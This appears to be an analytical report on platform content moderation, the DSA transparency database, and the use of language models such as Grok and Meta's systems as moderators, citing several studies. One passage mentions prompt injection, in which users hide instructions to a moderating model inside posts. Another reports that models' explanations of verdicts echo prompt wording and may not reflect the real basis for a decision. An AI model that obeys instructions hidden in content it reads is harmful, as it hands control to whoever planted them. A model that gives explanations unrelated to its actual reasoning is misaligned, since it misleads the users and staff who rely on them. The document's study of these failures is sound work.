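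Some platforms have nevertheless used appeals to measure accuracy. According to Tech Policy Press' *Is the Digital Services Act truly a transparency machine*, before the harmonized reports TikTok defined its error rate as the share of videos and advertisements it reinstated after an appeal, and counted the rest as accurate. If that means the share of all removals, the imaginary platform above would be 99.8 percent accurate by this measure. X reported the rate at which it overturned suspensions, whether or not software had made them. Google checked a sample, which is the better method.

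A modest random sample would answer most of the question. If reviewers re-examine a random 400 of a million removals and find 32 mistakes, the error rate is about 8 percent, and very probably between 5 and 11. Meta estimates its precision this way. Outsiders can't, because they can sample the database's statements but can't see the posts.

All platforms must now include accuracy figures in their harmonized reports, and these figures also need careful reading. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' videos was 98.9 percent accurate but had a recall of 0.15 percent. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that a system catches. Both figures can be right because most videos break no rule. If 1,000 of 100,000 videos break a rule, software that flags nothing is correct about the other 99,000 and is therefore 99 percent accurate. YouTube's recall is so low that it may reflect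 an odd method of calculation more than the software's performance. Facebook's recall of 52 percent is easier to believe, and would mean that its systems miss almost half of rule-breaking items.

### What "fully automated" leaves open

A platform can correctly enter "fully automated" in the database for very different processes, and the decisions will look the same there. Software may have matched a video to the fingerprint of one that a person banned years ago. It may have applied a written rule, such as a limit on how many messages a new account can send in an hour. Or a classifier may have judged a post unlike anything in its training examples. The software has no discretion over the case in the first two processes and some in the third.

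The field therefore records only whether a person took part in a decision before it took effect, not who chose the standard. When Google Shopping withdraws the kettle, the software has to recognize a banner in a photograph, and it may mistake a label on the box for one. But somebody at Google decided that banners were unacceptable, and the software would remove them even if shoppers liked them.

According to the European Commission, 99 percent of the moderation decisions in the database from the first half of 2025 were made to enforce the platforms' own terms, not in response to a report of illegal content. Company staff wrote those terms, chose which ones software would enforce, and set how certain the software had to be before it acted.

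How much the staff settled in advance depends on the rule. In the 2023 sample, a third of TikTok's statements about breaches of its terms cited harassment and bullying, which is much harder to define than a banner. A classifier applying that rule may shift the standard a little, and over millions of removals that shift could matter more than the policy's wording. A researcher would have to compare the removed posts with the written rule to find out.

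The label "not automated" doesn't show how much discretion a person had, either. In 2022, for example, Meta's ordinary reviewers could not exempt a post from removal for being newsworthy, but a platform would accurately record a removal by a reviewer under that restriction as a person's decision.

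## Language models as moderators

For years, automated moderation systems mostly matched files against known fingerprints or scored posts with classifiers trained on labeled examples. X and Meta now also use large language models, which can evaluate a post against a written rule. This affects who interprets the rule.

### From labeled examples to written rules

In the older method, a company writes guidelines, has reviewers label thousands of posts according to them, and trains a classifier on the labels, without giving it the guidelines themselves. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García et al., 2025) describes a newer method, in which staff put the guidelines into the prompt given to a language model. They can then change how the model moderates by editing a sentence, without labeling new posts or retraining anything.

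*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a moderation prompt that contains a task instruction, the policy and the post, and can also include the account's name, bio and country. The model writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict with a probability, which the system compares with a threshold. Staff therefore still choose how certain the model has to be, as they do with a classifier.

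Suppose a platform bans slurs but lets people quote them to condemn them. A bus driver posts a list of slurs that passengers have shouted at her, with the caption "Tuesday on the number 12". She doesn't say she objects to them, so it is unclear whether she is condemning them.

With the older method, the reviewers who labeled similar posts have already answered that question. If they allowed 80 out of 100 such lists, the classifier will probably allow this one, although nobody wrote down that a bare quotation is acceptable. With the newer method, possibly nobody has labeled a similar post. The model has to decide whether the caption amounts to condemnation, and it will probably decide the same way for every similar post. A policy writer who notices the problem can add that a quotation by the person insulted counts as condemnation, and the verdict may change across the platform the same day.

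The discretion reviewers once had over the standard thus passes to whoever writes the prompt in the cases that person foresees, and to the model in the rest. Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, point out that engineers who adjust prompts end up interpreting policy, often without training in it. They also worry that companies will come to prefer rules that a model handles easily. A ban on all slurs, quoted or not, would be much simpler to apply than the rule in the example, but it would be worse for the driver.

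A platform that rents its model from another company has to share control of the model's instructions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the model is supposed to follow the platform's moderation instructions only where they agree with higher-ranking instructions. The paper also warns that users can hide instructions to the model inside posts (prompt injection), and concludes that a policy in a prompt is not stable enough on its own.

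### Grok's labels on X

X's published code includes ways for a language model to influence the feed. Bekavac and Mayer found that the September 2025 version can attach 13 annotations from Grok to each post, including labels for spam, gore, violence, adult content and low quality, a "slop" score, and the post's political inclination. Four filters can drop posts that Grok has labeled as spam, gore, violent or adult. The annotations and filters are off by default, but X sets the live values elsewhere, so the code shows that X built this system but not how much of it was running.

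The filters only check whether a label is present. All of the interpretation happens when Grok assigns the label, and the release does not define "slop", "spam" or "low quality". Such names are a poor guide to what the labels cover. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Meta, whose AI agent Muse was told that certain web addresses were on a "safety blocklist". The list included the sites of The New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

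A comment in X's code describes the political label as "used only for metrics tracking", and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score multiplier or model input that uses it. The code can record how many left, right and neutral posts it served to each viewer, together with the viewer's user ID, though this logging is off by default. The published feed code supports X's description, but it doesn't show what unpublished systems might do with the counts.

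Grok labels each post once and X stores the result, so every viewer's feed uses the same label. An auditor who ran the same model on the same post could get a different answer. Publishing the prompts would therefore help outsiders understand the standard but would not let them reproduce a particular decision.

X calls this part of the system Grox in its 2026 repository. X describes it as a set of classifiers and other tools for detecting spam, categorizing posts and enforcing policy. X left the prompts out of the August release to reduce the system's "gameability", according to a comment in the code. People who knew the prompts could write posts to get around them.

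Onyx Digital Intelligence, in *Excluded to reduce gameability*, a blog post about that release, traces how X handles coordinated spam in replies:

1. Code skips threads whose author has fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips replies from accounts with a high reputation score or the grey badge X gives to governments and officials.
2. A language model reads the thread and lists the replies it considers spam.
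3. Fixed checks throw out the result if the newest reply isn't on the list, if the list contains only one reply, or if the thread's author has already answered the account in question.
4. If the result survives, X sets the reply's ranking score to zero and adds a label that can limit who sees it.

The blog approves of this design because the model only proposes accusations and fixed code decides whether they stand. That is mostly fair, but the code's checks can only cancel an accusation. None of them tests whether the replies are spam, so the model still has discretion over that question in the cases that reach it. Staff decided which accounts the model may never accuse. It is also uncertain which model is used, because the code refers to one from Google's Gemma family.

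X's reason for withholding the prompts is convincing for spam, since spammers adapt quickly to any rule they can read. It is less convincing for "low quality", because if X's definition is good, people who write to satisfy it will, up to a point, write better posts.

### What Meta and TikTok took from reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools use large language models, and that Meta had been paying companies such as Accenture for human review. Meta said the new systems would suit repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People would still handle the riskiest decisions, including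 appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

By June, language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta, the Financial Times reported. Meta wanted them to handle 90 percent of requests for certain types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Social Media Today applies the 90 percent figure to content review in general. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year, though Meta denies that cost was the reason for the change.

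It is unclear how many contract reviewers have lost their jobs. Meta announced in the spring that it would lay off around 10 percent of its own workforce, but that figure covers the whole company. In November, employees told The Guardian that "skeleton teams" were now moderating content, with some teams cut by half or two-thirds (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee tried to raise a problem with certain teams and found that they no longer existed.

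Less is known about TikTok. In July 2026 it revealed plans to cut 300 jobs, and RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) cites the cuts as an example of companies replacing moderators with AI. TikTok's EU moderation team had already shrunk by about 40 percent since October 2024. Neither figure shows whether a language model or an ordinary classifier took over the work.

### Meta's accuracy figures

Meta says its new systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10 percent more violations. Both figures are relative to a human error rate that Meta did not give with them. The improvement may also vary widely between types of content. In March, Meta reported that in early tests its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. If the two sets of tests are comparable, mistakes on some other types of content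 must have fallen by less than 13 percent or risen.

The total number of mistakes also depends on how many posts are reviewed, as it did after Meta's changes in 2025. If software makes 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on the same posts but reviews twice as many posts, it will make 74 percent more mistakes in total (0.87 × 2 = 1.74). It may still be worth using, because it will also find many more violations.

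Meta also said in its March integrity report that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That is a percentage of everything posted, most of which nobody would think of removing. If people posted 200 billion items, a rate below 0.1 percent could still mean up to almost 200 million wrongful removals.

Employees told The Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that break no rule. Meta says the systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was around 80 languages. Both can be true, because a model may process a language and still misjudge jokes in it. The employees have reason to dislike a program that is eliminating their colleagues' jobs, and Meta has reason to defend it, so a test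 by outsiders on a random sample of decisions would be better evidence than either account.

Meta has also begun to use AI models to estimate how much harmful content remains on its platforms. Any mistakes these models share with the ones that remove posts won't appear in the estimates.

According to heise online, Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so its method also relies on more than a policy in a prompt. Those reviewers' readings of the rules therefore still influence the results, but Meta will have fewer new decisions to train on as reviewers leave.

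### Whether models apply a rule consistently

Palla and colleagues tested how much the wording of a prompt affects a language model's moderation decisions. With moderators from a music platform, they labeled 2,115 requests for playlists, then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to sort requests into categories such as hate and self-harm. They reworded the moderation policy in the prompt in several ways without changing its meaning. The model was most accurate with a version that used sections and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy version. Switching between plain text and data formats such as JSON also changed the results.

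Two versions of the prompt, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were almost equally accurate, at 78.90 and 78.97 percent, but gave different answers to some of the same requests. Two prompts that each misjudge 210 out of 1,000 posts may be wrong about the same 210, or may disagree about as many as 420. A company that compared only their accuracy would see almost no difference, even though changing the punctuation would cause some users' posts to be removed.

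Differences between models are larger. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven systems. They combined the same phrases with 125 groups of people to compare how each system scored identical insults against different targets. The table shows the average hate speech score, from 0 to 1, for two of those groups.

| System | Insults against "woke people" | Insults against Christians |
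|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Google's Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

The scores partly reflect different scales. OpenAI's service seems to flag anything above about 0.40 and Mistral's anything above about 0.63, so their scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's higher score for Christians may also be deliberate, since many definitions of hate speech cover religion but not political opinions.

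Fasching and Lelkes intentionally gave the models no definition of hate speech, so their study is good evidence that models have different standards of their own, which matters whenever a policy is vague. It is weaker evidence of how models behave when a platform gives them a detailed rule.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested what a definition adds. They used 300 short texts, about half from Twitter and the rest from research datasets that include made-up examples. Each contained one of three slurs, aimed at Black people, gay people or women. Members of those communities had judged whether each text used the slur as an insult or reclaimed it, for instance as a sign of friendship. Chance and Chang compared the majority's judgment with the verdicts of four general language models and four systems built for moderation.

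Agreement was poor, with the eight systems scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About 59 percent of the texts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59 percent of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service beat that, and only after they received explicit definitions. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

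The definitions brought four systems closer to the communities' judgment and made two worse. For ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. This lowered the model's estimated chance of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for real insults, so the sentence protected some harmless texts partly by making the model more lenient overall.

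The comparison was somewhat unfair to the software. The human judges were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but systems such as WildGuard, which accept no instructions, could not be told this. WildGuard's developers also designed it mainly for conversations with chatbots. Most of the models are about two years old, and newer ones may well do better.

Even a better model would need to know who is speaking, and that information can mislead it. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that adding signs of the speaker's ethnicity could reverse a model's verdict on hate speech, though larger models were more robust. A platform would want a model to consider the speaker's identity when someone reclaims a slur, but to ignore it in an ordinary complaint, such as one about the buses.

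### One reader instead of thousands

The best argument for language models as moderators is that they can apply the whole policy to everyone. In 2022, Meta's ordinary reviewers could not apply the exception for newsworthy posts, but a company can put every exception into the prompt of a single model that moderates all users' posts.

The same uniformity makes a misreading more serious. Suppose 1,000 people post lists like the bus driver's, which the policy is meant to allow. If one reviewer in ten misunderstands the rule, reviewers will wrongly remove about 100 posts, and a different reviewer would probably restore most of those on appeal. If a model misunderstands the rule, it may remove all 1,000 and then reject the appeals for the same reason. But once staff notice, they may be able to fix every case with one edit, which they can't do with thousands of reviewers.

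Checking the decision with a different model would help only if that model had different weaknesses. Chance and Chang's systems varied widely, but all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed.

Language models can also explain each decision, which would improve on the standard sentence that TikTok once used in nearly all of its notices to European users. But a plausible explanation may not be the real one. In Chance and Chang's test, the models' explanations borrowed words from the definitions they were given, whatever the verdict. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was *not* reclaimed. The definitions changed the explanations more than the decisions. If a threshold also applies, the driver might be told that her caption failed to condemn the slurs, even though her post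 would have stayed up if staff had set the threshold slightly higher.

Replacing reviewers with language models spares people from looking at the worst material. Meta agreed to provide counseling for its moderators in a 2020 legal settlement and lets them blur images or remove the color, but RMIT notes that a recent study questioned whether this works. The benefit is incomplete because people also have to train and test the models. Workers have classified distressing images for OpenAI, and a man who tested safety guardrails for Meta described spending days pretending to be suicidal.

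When a model makes a bad decision, it can be hard to tell whether the policy was badly worded or the model misinterpreted it. Palla and colleagues recommend recording every change to a prompt and the reason for it. The record would also have to include changes of model. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and has told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. That switch could reverse the verdict on the driver's post even if the policy stayed the same.
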